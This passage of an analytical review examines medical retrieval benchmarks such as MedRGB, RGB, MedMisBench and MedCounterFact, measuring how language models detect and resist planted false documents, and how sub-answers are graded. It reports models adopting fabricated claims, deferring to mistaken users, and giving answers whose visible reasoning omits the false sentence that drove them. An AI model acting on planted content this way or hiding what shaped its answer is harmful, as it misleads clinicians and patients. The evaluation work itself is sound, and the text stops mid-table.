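*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between graders, but its argument applies to any yes-or-no classifier. The share of documents that a model flags is sensitivity × (share false) + false-alarm rate × (share correct). If the share of false documents rises, the share flagged rises by J times that increase. GPT-3.5 flags 11.9% of BioASQ documents when none are false and 28.8% when all are, so its J is 0.169, and replacing every correct document with a false one adds only 16.9 percentage points to the share flagged. The same algebra can be used to correct graders' scores.

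Collot and colleagues also give an example in which the classifier with the higher accuracy is the wrong choice by their standard. Only 8.3% of the items are violations. Classifier A catches 76% of them and clears 85% of the harmless items, while classifier B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because nearly all the items are harmless and B clears more of them, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

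For MedRGB with five documents, J comes out as follows.

| Model | BioASQ | PubMedQA | MedQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.169 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3-70b | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.134 | 0.125 |

GPT-3.5 is the best detector on the two sets of research questions, and Llama is the best on the two sets of exam questions, even though Llama flags the fewest false documents on all four sets. Llama almost never flags a correct document (its specificity is at least 99.3% on every set), so its few flags are more informative. Llama seems to flag so few of GPT-4o's false documents largely because it is less likely to flag any document.

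Some of these gaps, such as 0.082 against 0.081, are too small to mean much, and Ngo and colleagues report no margins of error. Every value in the table is close to 0, so none of the three models was very good at telling true documents from false ones.

J treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but in a medical system, accepting a wrong dose is probably worse than discarding one good abstract out of ten. Someone choosing a model for medical use therefore needs to see sensitivity and specificity separately.

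### When false documents are rare

Most real collections presumably contain a far smaller share of false documents than MedRGB's mixtures. Suppose 5% of the documents are false and the models keep the sensitivity and specificity they had on BioASQ. Out of 1,000 documents, 50 are false and 950 correct.

| Model | False documents flagged (of 50) | Correct documents flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
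| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 113 | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 30 | 18% |
| Llama-3-70b | 4 | 5 | 47% |

About eight in nine of GPT-3.5's flags would be false alarms, although it is the best detector of the three on this question set. If half the documents were false, 71% of its flags would be right. The same model has a lower share of correct flags when errors are rare because there are many more correct documents for it to flag by mistake.

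The share of Llama's flags that are right, 47%, is sensitive to small changes in its false-alarm rate, which is only 0.5%. If that rate were 1%, the share would fall to about 30%. A clinician who relied on Llama's flags would also miss 46 of the 50 false documents.

False alarms also add up across the documents for a single question. If GPT-3.5 flagged each document independently, it would raise at least one false alarm on 47% of the questions where all five documents were correct. The true figure is probably lower, since a model's flags are likely to cluster on certain questions. Even so, if a system warned users about every flagged document, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

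### RGB's detection and correction rates

RGB's error detection rate counts replies rather than documents. Chen and colleagues measured it in two ways, by searching replies for the exact sentence required and by having ChatGPT judge the wording. In English, ChatGPT's rate was slightly lower (7% against 8%) even though it accepts more wordings, so it must have rejected at least one reply that contained the required sentence. Chen and colleagues don't say why.

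Counting replies gives a higher detection rate than counting documents, because a reply counts as a detection if it flags even one document. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.6% of BioASQ documents when all five documents for a question were false. If its flags were independent, it would have flagged at least one document on 52% of the questions. The same behaviour could therefore score 14% on one benchmark and 52% on another.

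Both of RGB's rates cover only questions with false documents, so they measure sensitivity. RGB has no matching rate for false alarms. A model that put the fixed sentence in every reply would score 100%.

In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) used the same measure when they reran RGB's test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. With RGB's original set-up, GPT-3.5 detected errors in 7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 77%. The researchers then turned the documents into a knowledge graph, a structured list of entities and the relations between them, and tried several prompts. When the prompt told the model to combine the graph with its own knowledge, the detection rate rose to 94.9% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

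That could be a huge improvement, or the new set-up could simply make the models report errors almost every time, whether or not they are there. Amamou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for these figures, so we can't tell which. One reason to suspect the second is that GPT-4o-mini answered only 35.4% of the questions correctly in the set-up where it detected every error, down from 71% in the original one.

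RGB's correction rate is the share of detected errors for which the model also gives the right answer. ChatGPT's 57.14% in English is 4 out of 7, because ChatGPT, acting as the judge, found that only 7 of the replies to 100 English questions had identified an error. The Chinese rates are also based on very few detected errors: 33.33% is 1 of 3, and 25.00% for Qwen-7B-Chat is 1 of 4. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 7 runs from about 25% to 84%, so the correction rate gives little evidence of how well ChatGPT corrects errors.

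Even with larger numbers, correction rates are hard to compare between models, because each model's rate is calculated only from the errors it detected. A model that flags errors only when its confidence is high can get a high correction rate while missing nearly all of them. Multiplying the detection rate by the correction rate gives the share of all errors that a model both detected and corrected. In RGB's original set-up, GPT-3.5 detected and corrected 4 errors in 100. Amamou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini, 77% detected and 100% of those corrected, come to 77 in 100.

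The detection rate multiplied by the correction rate should also agree with the reported accuracy, but in Amamou and colleagues' results it doesn't always. With the combined prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected 100% of the errors and corrected 85.9% of them, so about 86% of its answers should have been right, but the reported accuracy is 35.4%. The two figures must come from different replies or from different ways of marking them.

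### Whether the model found the actual error

A MedRGB flag covers a whole document, which may be 400 words long. A model that flags the abstract on freezing of gait gets the same credit whether it noticed that ibuprofen doesn't belong there or objected to a true sentence about brain stimulation.

Asking the model to quote the error isn't a sufficient fix, as Zhang and Beheshti (2026) found with patient notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They tested 15 open-weight models on four datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese, including part of MEDEC. Each note with an error is paired with an error-free version that differs by one sentence. The model sees one note at a time, quotes its evidence, gives a short analysis and then says whether there is an error. It gets credit for a pair only if it flags the note with the error and clears the other.

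Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right when the dataset is balanced. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that. The worst, Gemma 3-4B, caught 94.2% of the errors but marked only 7.2% of the correct notes as correct, and got 4.6% of the pairs right. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model tested, got 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs right, so these results shouldn't be taken as the limit for stronger models.

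Zhang and Beheshti looked at the MEDEC pairs where a model had flagged both the correct note and the note with the error. In about 70% of these pairs, the model had quoted the altered sentence from the note with the error, compared with the 12.6% expected from picking a sentence at random. In 38%, it had quoted both that sentence and the matching sentence from the correct note. In these pairs, the models often picked out the sentence where an error would be but couldn't tell whether it contained one.

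Zhang and Beheshti also show that the F1 score, a common summary measure, hides this. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, and ignores correct acceptances. A model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced dataset but gets no pairs right. On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

MedRGB could be scored in the same way, since each false document has a true original. In the published results, GPT-3.5 missed 71.2% of the false BioASQ documents and flagged 11.9% of the correct ones. If the false documents are altered versions of those same correct ones, the model made a mistake on at most 83.1% of the pairs, so it judged both documents correctly in at least 16.9%. The upper limit is 28.8%, the share of false documents it caught. For Llama, the range is 7.8% to 8.3%.

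### Whether the warning produced the flag

RGB and MedRGB both include a warning in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues say they test only this situation. MedRGB's form also requires a true-or-false verdict on every document. The results therefore don't show how often a model would point out an error without being asked, as would usually be the case when someone types a medical question into a search tool.

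It's unclear how much a warning helps. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave six models a passage arguing for a wrong answer and counted how often each model adopted that answer on questions it could otherwise get right. Adding a simple warning to the prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini less susceptible but made no significant difference to four smaller open models. In *When Context Misleads*, even a strong warning left most of the problem in place.

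A warning can also make a model flag notes whether or not they contain errors. Zhang and Beheshti tried the opposite, telling models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. On at least one dataset, seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to flagging a minority. But at least 13 of the 15 stayed below 25% on the pairs whichever prompt they were given. The wording affected how often the models flagged notes much more than how well they told correct notes from incorrect ones.

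To separate these effects, a tester needs to run the same documents, including correct ones, with and without the warning. If the warning raises hits and false alarms by the same amount, J doesn't change, and the model has only become more likely to flag documents, whether or not they contain errors. Like ClashEval, the benchmark in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes correct context, so a model can't do well by rejecting all the context it is given.

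### What a report should print

A single detection rate isn't enough to judge a model. The table lists the information a reader would need and gives the available values for GPT-3.5 on BioASQ with five documents.

| Figure | GPT-3.5 on BioASQ |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, with the number of false documents | 28.8% of about 3,090 |
| Specificity, with the number of correct documents | 88.1% of about 3,090 |
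| Score of a model that never flags, at each mixture | Equal to p |
| Share of flags that are right if 5% of documents are false | 11% |
| Pairs of true and altered documents both labelled correctly | Between 16.9% and 28.8%, if the two runs used the same documents |
| Flagged errors that the model also corrected, as a count | Not reported |
| Flags that were missing or unreadable | Not reported |
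| Sensitivity and specificity without a warning | Not tested |

Margins of error should be calculated with the question as the unit, because the five documents for each question share a topic and the model judges them in a single reply. Ngo and colleagues could calculate nearly all of the missing figures from their existing outputs, and only the last row would require running the models again.

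## How models have answered when given false medical documents

Users of a medical system see its final answer, which can be correct even if the model noticed none of the false documents. Results from tests of final answers vary widely with the model, the type of question and whether the false claim directly answers the question. Models also change quickly, so each figure below applies only to the named model on the date it was tested.

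### MedRGB's main questions

In 2024, Ngo and colleagues gave three models the same main questions with different mixtures of false and correct documents. The table compares each model's scores with the two most extreme mixtures to its score with no documents.

| Question set | Model | No documents | Five false | Five correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | GPT-3.5 | 77.7% | 63.3% | 79.8% |
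| BioASQ | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| BioASQ | Llama-3-70b | 82.9% | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 49.8% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 47.0% | 40.8% | 59.4% |
| PubMedQA | Llama-3-70b | 59.2% | 42.2% | 62.8% |
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 50.4% | 56.7% |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| MedQA | Llama-3-70b | 82.9% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
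| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| MMLU | Llama-3-70b | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

Making all five documents false lowered the models' scores by 15 to 23 points on the two sets of research questions, but by only 0 to 6 points on the two sets of exam questions. A likely reason is that BioASQ and PubMedQA base their questions on published research, which MedRGB's search also covers, so a retrieved abstract may contain the exact finding that settles the question. If GPT-4o reverses that finding, the abstract's answer changes from yes to no. Exam questions mostly test general medical knowledge, and a model that has this knowledge can answer correctly even if an altered abstract is wrong about a related matter.

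GPT-4o-mini scored 79.2% on MedQA with no documents and 71.4% with documents, whether those were all false or all correct. The drop of nearly eight points seems to come from having documents at all rather than from their being false. MedRGB's other tests help to show which part of the task causes the drop, because they add the parts one at a time.

| What GPT-4o-mini had to deal with | MedQA | BioASQ |
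| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| Five retrieved documents | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| Five documents and their sub-questions | 72.6% | 85.6% |
| The same, with a warning and error flags to fill in | 71.4% | 85.3% |
| The same, with all five documents false | 71.4% | 70.6% |

On MedQA, the score fell from 79.2% to 71.4%. The whole drop occurred before any documents were falsified, and more than half of it came when sub-questions were added. Ngo and colleagues suggest that sub-questions can confine a model's reasoning to the matters they raise. The drop therefore mostly reflects a longer and more distracting task rather than misinformation. On BioASQ, the extra tasks did not lower the score, and the false documents account for the entire drop of 14.7 points.

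The false documents could have lowered accuracy slightly even though the two MedQA scores are identical. With 1,273 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

### Steady accuracy with poor detection

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA probably held up, despite its poor detection of false facts, because those facts seldom decided the main question. If they decided one question in ten, a model that accepted all of them would lose at most ten percentage points, and fewer if it would have missed some of those questions anyway.

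An average can also stay steady while many individual answers change. False documents may turn some right answers wrong, while the true material left in them turns some wrong answers right. Ngo and colleagues report only totals, so the number of answers that changed is unknown. A 2026 test that counted the changes found many, even though the average stayed nearly constant.

### False documents compared with irrelevant ones

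Ngo and colleagues make the surprising claim that these results show models doing better with false documents than with irrelevant ones. They conclude that models draw useful information from the false documents, and they see this as a problem for a system that has to be reliable.

On BioASQ, the three models answered 63.3% to 70.6% of questions correctly with five false documents, but only 6.0% to 10.2% with five irrelevant ones. This gap mostly reflects how often the models declined to answer. Only the test with irrelevant documents offered "insufficient information" as a reply, and that reply counted as a failure to answer correctly. With five irrelevant documents, GPT-3.5 gave it to 82.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini to 90.0% and Llama-3-70b to 93.2%.

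GPT-4o-mini got about 94% of the questions it answered right, but it presumably answered the ones it found easiest, so looking only at the questions the models answered doesn't solve the problem.

MedRGB's integration test allows a fairer comparison with the robustness test. Both have sub-questions, and the published short form of the integration test's prompt doesn't offer "insufficient information" as an answer. At p = 20, the model gets one correct document and four others in both tests, and those four are irrelevant in the integration test and false in the robustness test.

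| Question set | Companion documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | Four irrelevant | 66.3% | 73.0% | 59.4% |
| BioASQ | Four false | 67.8% | 76.1% | 70.4% |
| PubMedQA | Four irrelevant | 45.2% | 40.6% | 35.8% |
| PubMedQA | Four false | 45.2% | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| MedQA | Four irrelevant | 57.3% | 72.2% | 66.5% |
| MedQA | Four false | 51.7% | 70.8% | 67.1% |
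| MMLU | Four irrelevant | 66.0% | 80.5% | 71.9% |
| MMLU | Four false | 61.8% | 80.5% | 72.9% |

The advantage of false documents on BioASQ shrinks from more than 50 points to between 1.5 and 11. It nearly disappears on the exam questions, where GPT-3.5 does clearly worse with false documents than with irrelevant ones. The comparison isn't exact because MedRGB asks sub-questions only about relevant documents, so the model answers one in the integration test and five in the robustness test.

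On MedQA, the models rarely declined to answer when given twenty irrelevant documents. GPT-4o-mini declined to answer 3.0% of the questions and got 73.4% right, compared with 71.2% when given ten false documents. Llama declined 3.6% and got 74.2% right, compared with 69.3% with false documents. Irrelevant documents seem to have done less harm than false ones, although the two conditions also differed in the number of documents and the presence of sub-questions.

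Only the smaller advantage on research questions remains of the claim, and Ngo and colleagues are probably right about its cause. An altered abstract can keep most of its true content, as the one on freezing of gait did. Doubling the number of false documents from five to ten raised accuracy on BioASQ from 63.3% to 68.8% for GPT-3.5, from 70.6% to 75.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 68.3% to 73.1% for Llama. That shouldn't happen if false documents contain nothing useful. The share of false documents that the models flagged hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from contradictions being easier to spot with more documents.

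Retrieval often returns irrelevant documents in ordinary use. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check the passages retrieved for 200 questions and the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B wrote with and without those passages. Only 22% of the top 16 passages supported any of the statements that a correct answer needed. Retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by up to 6%, although nobody had planted anything false. Llama's accuracy was more than 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it relied on relevant ones.

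These findings also raise doubt about MedRGB's assumption that every document retrieved for a question is relevant to it, because Kim and colleagues used the same retriever, MedCPT. When Ngo and colleagues gave models five supposedly relevant documents, the models rejected about a third or more of them as irrelevant, and some of those rejections may have been correct.

### When the false claim is the answer

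False documents lower accuracy far more when they contradict the answer itself, as they do for RGB's general-knowledge questions. In the 2026 rerun of RGB, Amamou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93% without documents to 9% with false ones, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 96% to 71%.

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate was 77% in RGB but 10 to 14% for MedRGB's false documents. RGB counts replies, whereas MedRGB counts documents. GPT-4o-mini could also already answer 96% of RGB's questions, while some of MedRGB's facts are too obscure for any model to have learned. The gap therefore doesn't show that medical errors are inherently that much harder to spot.

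Interpreting such results requires a control with genuine documents. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, which again used general questions, some of them about health, GPT-4o first answered 74 of 100 correctly from memory. Given three false passages, it abandoned 42 of those 74 correct answers (57%). Given three genuine Wikipedia passages, it still abandoned 28 (38%). So false content accounts for only about a third of the 42 lost answers. The rest may be due to passages that were incomplete or irrelevant, since a search program had picked them.

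The 2025 health study by Amirshahi and colleagues is closer to what a patient might encounter. They gave six models a question about a treatment along with one web page, and checked whether the answer agreed with the medical evidence on whether the treatment works. The table covers three of the models, with the question worded neutrally. The invented pages are the "Liar" set, which a model wrote from scratch.

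| Questions | Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Invented page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 treatments | GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| COVID-19 treatments | GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| COVID-19 treatments | Phi-4 | 95.3% | 93.3% | 63.7% | 14.5% |
| Other treatments | GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Other treatments | GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
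| Other treatments | Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |

A single harmful page lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, then a new model, from 81.6% to 43.4% on questions about general treatments. When given an invented page, it was almost always wrong. These questions have only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would be more accurate.

All six models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than those about other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation. That is plausible, but the COVID-19 pages came from a collection of news sites and the others from a general web crawl, so the two sets may have differed in persuasiveness. The study is also small, with 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. Its margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each page were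 a separate observation, although up to ten pages of each kind share a question.

The study also varied the user's assumptions. For a treatment that doesn't work, a mistaken user might write "My doctor told me that..." and ask how it works, while a user who is right might write "I don't believe that. Right?" Without a page, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general questions correctly when the user was right and 66.7% when the user was wrong. With a harmful page, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. Amirshahi and colleagues describe this ordering as consistent across models, but there are exceptions, such as GPT-5 with helpful pages about COVID-19, which did better when the user was wrong (95.8%) than when the user was right (86.0%).

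Adding a helpful page to a false one restores some accuracy. When the user leaned toward the correct answer, GPT-4.1 got 1.7% of the general questions right with only an invented page. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second. When eight of ten passages were helpful, the model's accuracy was often 100%.

In the most realistic-looking part of the study, a ranking program chose the ten best passages for each question from the full pool of pages, and GPT-4.1 got 13.0% of the general questions right. This figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for ordinary web search, because language models had written misleading pages that made up more than three quarters of the pool. The ranking program also tended to rank these pages higher, so they made up about 94% of what the model was given.

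### Models tested in 2026

The newest models with results of this kind are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested these and others in eleven configurations, because some models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Newer models have come out since, and the rates may not hold for them.

MedMisBench has 10,932 medical questions. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one false sentence for every wrong option and one true sentence for the right option. Each false sentence is much shorter than a retrieved document, but it directly supports a wrong answer. In one example, a made-up threshold attributed to an authority leads a model to choose the wrong management for a melanoma.

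Adding one false sentence lowered the models' average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, usually by choosing the option that the false sentence supported. This share was highest, at 69.5%, when the false sentence cited an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note.

Models that scored higher on the original questions didn't reliably keep more of their correct answers when given false documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, had the best original score (83.5%) but fell to 29.9% with the false documents and lost 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4, at medium effort, started slightly lower at 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers.

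Zhou and colleagues then gave the models all the sentences for each question, including the true one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no sentences, but the models still changed 18.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They must have lost roughly 13 points from these changes and gained nearly as many on questions they had first answered wrong, presumably because the true sentence helped. Similar offsetting changes could explain why GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed at 71.4% in MedRGB. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while one of the other models lost 52.0%.

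Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the items, and in 84.3% of reviews they judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. In the other reviews, about one in six, the added sentence may have made a different answer defensible, or the question may have had no clear answer to start with.

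In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested whether models accept these sentences because of the fabricated medical argument or simply because they follow any statement about which option is right. Using 8,627 of the same questions, they compared the fabricated claim with a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. All three of their models chose the false option more often after the bare assertion.

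| Model | False option chosen after fabricated evidence | False option chosen after a bare assertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

GPT-5.4 rejected the fabricated evidence about four times out of five, which suggests that it weighed the medical content to some extent. It was easier to mislead when it had no content to examine.

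The effect also depended heavily on the apparent source. A bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 points when it seemed to come from an authority, 53 points when it had no stated source, and only 4 points when it came from the patient. This is a problem for retrieval because a retrieved medical document usually looks more like an authority than like a patient's opinion.

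Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked, on 1,153 of the questions, whether the models mentioned the false sentence. GPT-5.4's visible answers left out the fabricated evidence 52% of the time and the bare assertion 87% of the time. GPT-5.4 had adopted the fabricated evidence in 2% of the answers that didn't mention it, and the bare assertion in 61% of the answers that didn't mention it. A clinician who reads an answer that adopts the false sentence without mentioning it can't see what produced the answer. A mention doesn't always mean the model flagged the error, because a model can also repeat a false claim as its reason for choosing the wrong option.

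### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

The 809 items in MedCounterFact replace real treatments with substitutes, which makes the evidence in some of them absurd. In January 2026, Mo and colleagues published results for nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models.

The model answers "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Mo and colleagues report two measures:

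- The uncertain rate is the share of answers that are "uncertain".
- The evidence adherence rate is the share of answers that match what experts concluded about the original treatment from the same trials.

A high adherence rate is good for a real drug, but for mustard gas it means the model assessed a poison as though it were a medicine.

Each question came with one of four prompts. One contained only the question, and another added the trial reports. The other two contained the question, the reports, and either an instruction to be sceptical or a statement that the model was an experienced clinician and an author of Cochrane reviews.

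When given only the question, the models often answered "uncertain" about the substitute treatments, usually because they lacked evidence. They seldom pointed out that the treatment was a poison. Once they had the trial reports, they gave much the same answers about bowling balls and heroin as about the real treatments. Telling the models they were experts made no difference.

The sceptical prompt told the model to question the plausibility of the claims and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. It helped somewhat, raising the uncertain rate and lowering the adherence rate. But such a prompt can also make a model doubt sound trials, so the fair test is how much more often the model answers "uncertain" about the substitutes than about the real treatments. The average increase was below 0.13 for every model, or fewer than 13 extra "uncertain" answers per 100 questions.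 Llama-3.1-405B did about as poorly as far smaller models, and extra training on medical text didn't help HuatuoGPT-o1-7B.

In its written reasoning, one model took a SIM card to be perhaps "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". Another simply began calculating the results for "the ladder arm" of an HIV trial. Responses rarely included doubts about whether an article was valid, but one about cocaine did.

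Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from treatments using the internal representations of words in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. After about six mentions in a doctored trial report, the representation of "toaster" looked like that of a treatment. Random sentences from trials with "toaster" inserted didn't have this effect. The result covers only one word and one model, but it fits the pattern in the answers, where some initial doubt fades as the evidence builds up.

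### When a model should follow its documents

Mo and colleagues accept that following the documents is generally desirable, and they don't argue that models should reject all evidence that conflicts with what they learned in training. They say the boundary between faithfulness and safety is unclear, but object that the models they tested appear to have no such boundary.

There are strong reasons for a model to follow the documents it is given. Correct abstracts raised GPT-3.5's score on PubMedQA from 49.8% to 64.4%, and a model that relied only on its training would have gained nothing from them. Such a model might also reject surprising but true findings, such as the first report that amantadine eased Parkinson's disease.

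A system that passes on everything it retrieves also passes on any errors in it. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), found that all the models tested were vulnerable to faulty evidence, and calls them "obedient synthesizers". But the same models wrote much better conclusions with genuine studies than from memory, so relying on the documents they were given also helped them.

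Much of the disagreement is about what the user is asking. A typical MedCounterFact question begins "Given these studies", which can be read literally as a request for what the studies found. On that reading, if a doctored report has patients doing better on heroin, "higher" is the right answer. But the RGB and MedRGB prompts include a warning about factual errors and a request for correct facts, so a model that follows a false document there fails the task. The literal reading is also hard to defend for MedCounterFact's sceptical prompt, and the models still mostly accepted the evidence when given that prompt.

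A good answer could also report what the studies found and add that something must be wrong with them. MedCounterFact allows this, since the model writes out its reasons before it picks a label, and in one version of the test it can answer in any form. But explicit objections were rare, and they nearly disappeared once the models had the trial reports. I think the lack of objections is the more serious failure, because a reader can deal with strange evidence if the answer points out that it is strange.

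Mo and colleagues tried two ways of prompting models to object. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash first flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the model being tested saw those flags next to the trial reports. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge, then saw that answer together with the reports. With both methods, the models' reasoning showed more awareness of the problem and "uncertain" answers became slightly more common, but the models still tended to accept the evidence, even when the prompt pointed out what was wrong with it. Mo and colleagues conclude that the problem probably has to be fixed in training. However, they tried these methods only on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger model might make better use of the flags.

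## Scoring sub-answers by exact match and by a GPT grader

MedRGB also tests whether a model can state the specific fact each sub-question asks for. Ngo and colleagues grade every sub-answer by exact match and with a GPT-based score, and the two results differ widely. In one run on BioASQ, GPT-4o-mini's sub-answers scored 21.0 out of 100 by exact match and 80.4 by the GPT-based score.

### Exact match

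Exact match scores a sub-answer as 1 if its text is the same as the reference answer's, and 0 otherwise. The score for a test is the percentage of sub-answers that get 1.

Before comparing the texts, a program usually removes differences that shouldn't affect the meaning, a step called text normalisation. The scoring for *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading questions, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) describes the standard version, which also ignores capital letters and extra spaces. After these steps, "The left ventricle." matches "left ventricle".

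These rules can cause scoring errors in medical text. If a program deletes every full stop, "1.5 mg" becomes "15 mg", so a tenfold overdose counts as a match. If it deletes the word "a", "hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis". Ngo and colleagues don't say which normalisation they used, if any.

More often, exact match rejects a right answer because of its wording. Each question in *SQuAD*'s test set has at least three human answers, and when the researchers scored one against the others, the exact match score was 77.0%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". In *Quasar* (2017), human testers lost marks for writing "0" where the key had "zero". MedRGB has only one reference answer per sub-question, so a right answer has fewer chances to match.

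Some tests also give partial credit for shared words, which can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference answer is "amoxicillin 500 mg", the answer "amoxicillin 5,000 mg" scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. The answer "hypertension" scores 0 against the reference answer "high blood pressure" because they share no words.

### The three-level GPT-based score

For the GPT-based score, a GPT model reads the sub-question, the sub-answer and the reference answer, and compares their meaning. The prompt has three levels:

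- **1** if the sub-answer matches the reference answer completely in meaning.
- **0.5** if it matches some part of the reference answer and is relevant to the question.
- **0** if it is completely wrong or irrelevant.

The reported score is the average mark multiplied by 100. The table applies both methods to six invented sub-answers. The last column follows the written rule, but a real grader may not always do so.

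| Type of answer | Reference answer | Sub-answer | Exact match | GPT-based score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same words | left ventricle | The left ventricle. | 1 | 1 |
| Synonym | high blood pressure | hypertension | 0 | 1 |
| Longer correct phrase | metformin | metformin, usually taken with meals | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong dose | amoxicillin 500 mg | amoxicillin 5,000 mg | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partly right list | fever, rash and joint pain | fever and rash | 0 | 0.5 |
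| Negated statement | does not cross the placenta | crosses the placenta | 0 | 0 |

Exact match gives the same mark to an answer that uses a synonym and an answer that recommends an overdose. The GPT-based score separates them, but it gives the overdose the same mark as an incomplete list. The overdose answer names the right drug, which matches "some part" of the reference answer, so the rule allows half a mark even though the dose is ten times too high. A clinician would surely give it 0. The rule also doesn't cover an answer that contains the whole reference answer and adds something false.

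There is good evidence that graders agree with people better than exact match does. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, checked 1,288 short answers that eight models gave to general questions. The correlation with human judgments averaged 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for word overlap and 0.85 for the best of three graders, where 1 is perfect agreement.

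The figure of 0.22 is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. One of the eight models had no exact matches in the human-checked sample, partly because it wrote answers such as "38 years" where the key had a bare number. On the full set of questions, the same model matched the key 61.0% of the time on one dataset and 34.2% on another. The sample therefore seems to contain too many of the answers that exact match rejects.

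### The reason for half marks

Ngo and colleagues chose a lenient score because the sub-questions only support the main question. In their view, exact accuracy matters less for a sub-answer, which should earn some credit if it is roughly right and helps the model reach the main answer.

This aim is reasonable, but the grader's prompt contains neither the main question nor the answer options. The grader can therefore judge only how closely a sub-answer matches the reference answer, not whether it helps.

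An accurate sub-answer can also lead the model to the wrong main answer. In the case of the emaciated young gymnast whose periods have stopped, the model first got two relevant documents. It answered one sub-question about obesity and another about thyroid failure, in wording that appears to come straight from the documents, and then wrongly chose an underactive thyroid as the cause. With five documents, it correctly chose a hormonal shutdown, which fits her very low weight.

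The averages don't show much of a link between main answers and sub-answers either. On BioASQ, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the main questions rose from 66.3% to 82.9% when it was given five relevant documents instead of one, but its GPT-based score on the sub-questions stayed at 80.9. Ngo and colleagues conclude that improving the sub-answers may not help with the main task.

### Scores when the documents are true

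In the integration test, every document is an unaltered original, but some are irrelevant. The share of relevant documents is p. The table gives the scores with five documents, first with one relevant and then with all five relevant.

| Question set | Model | Exact match, one relevant | Exact match, five relevant | GPT-based, one relevant | GPT-based, five relevant |
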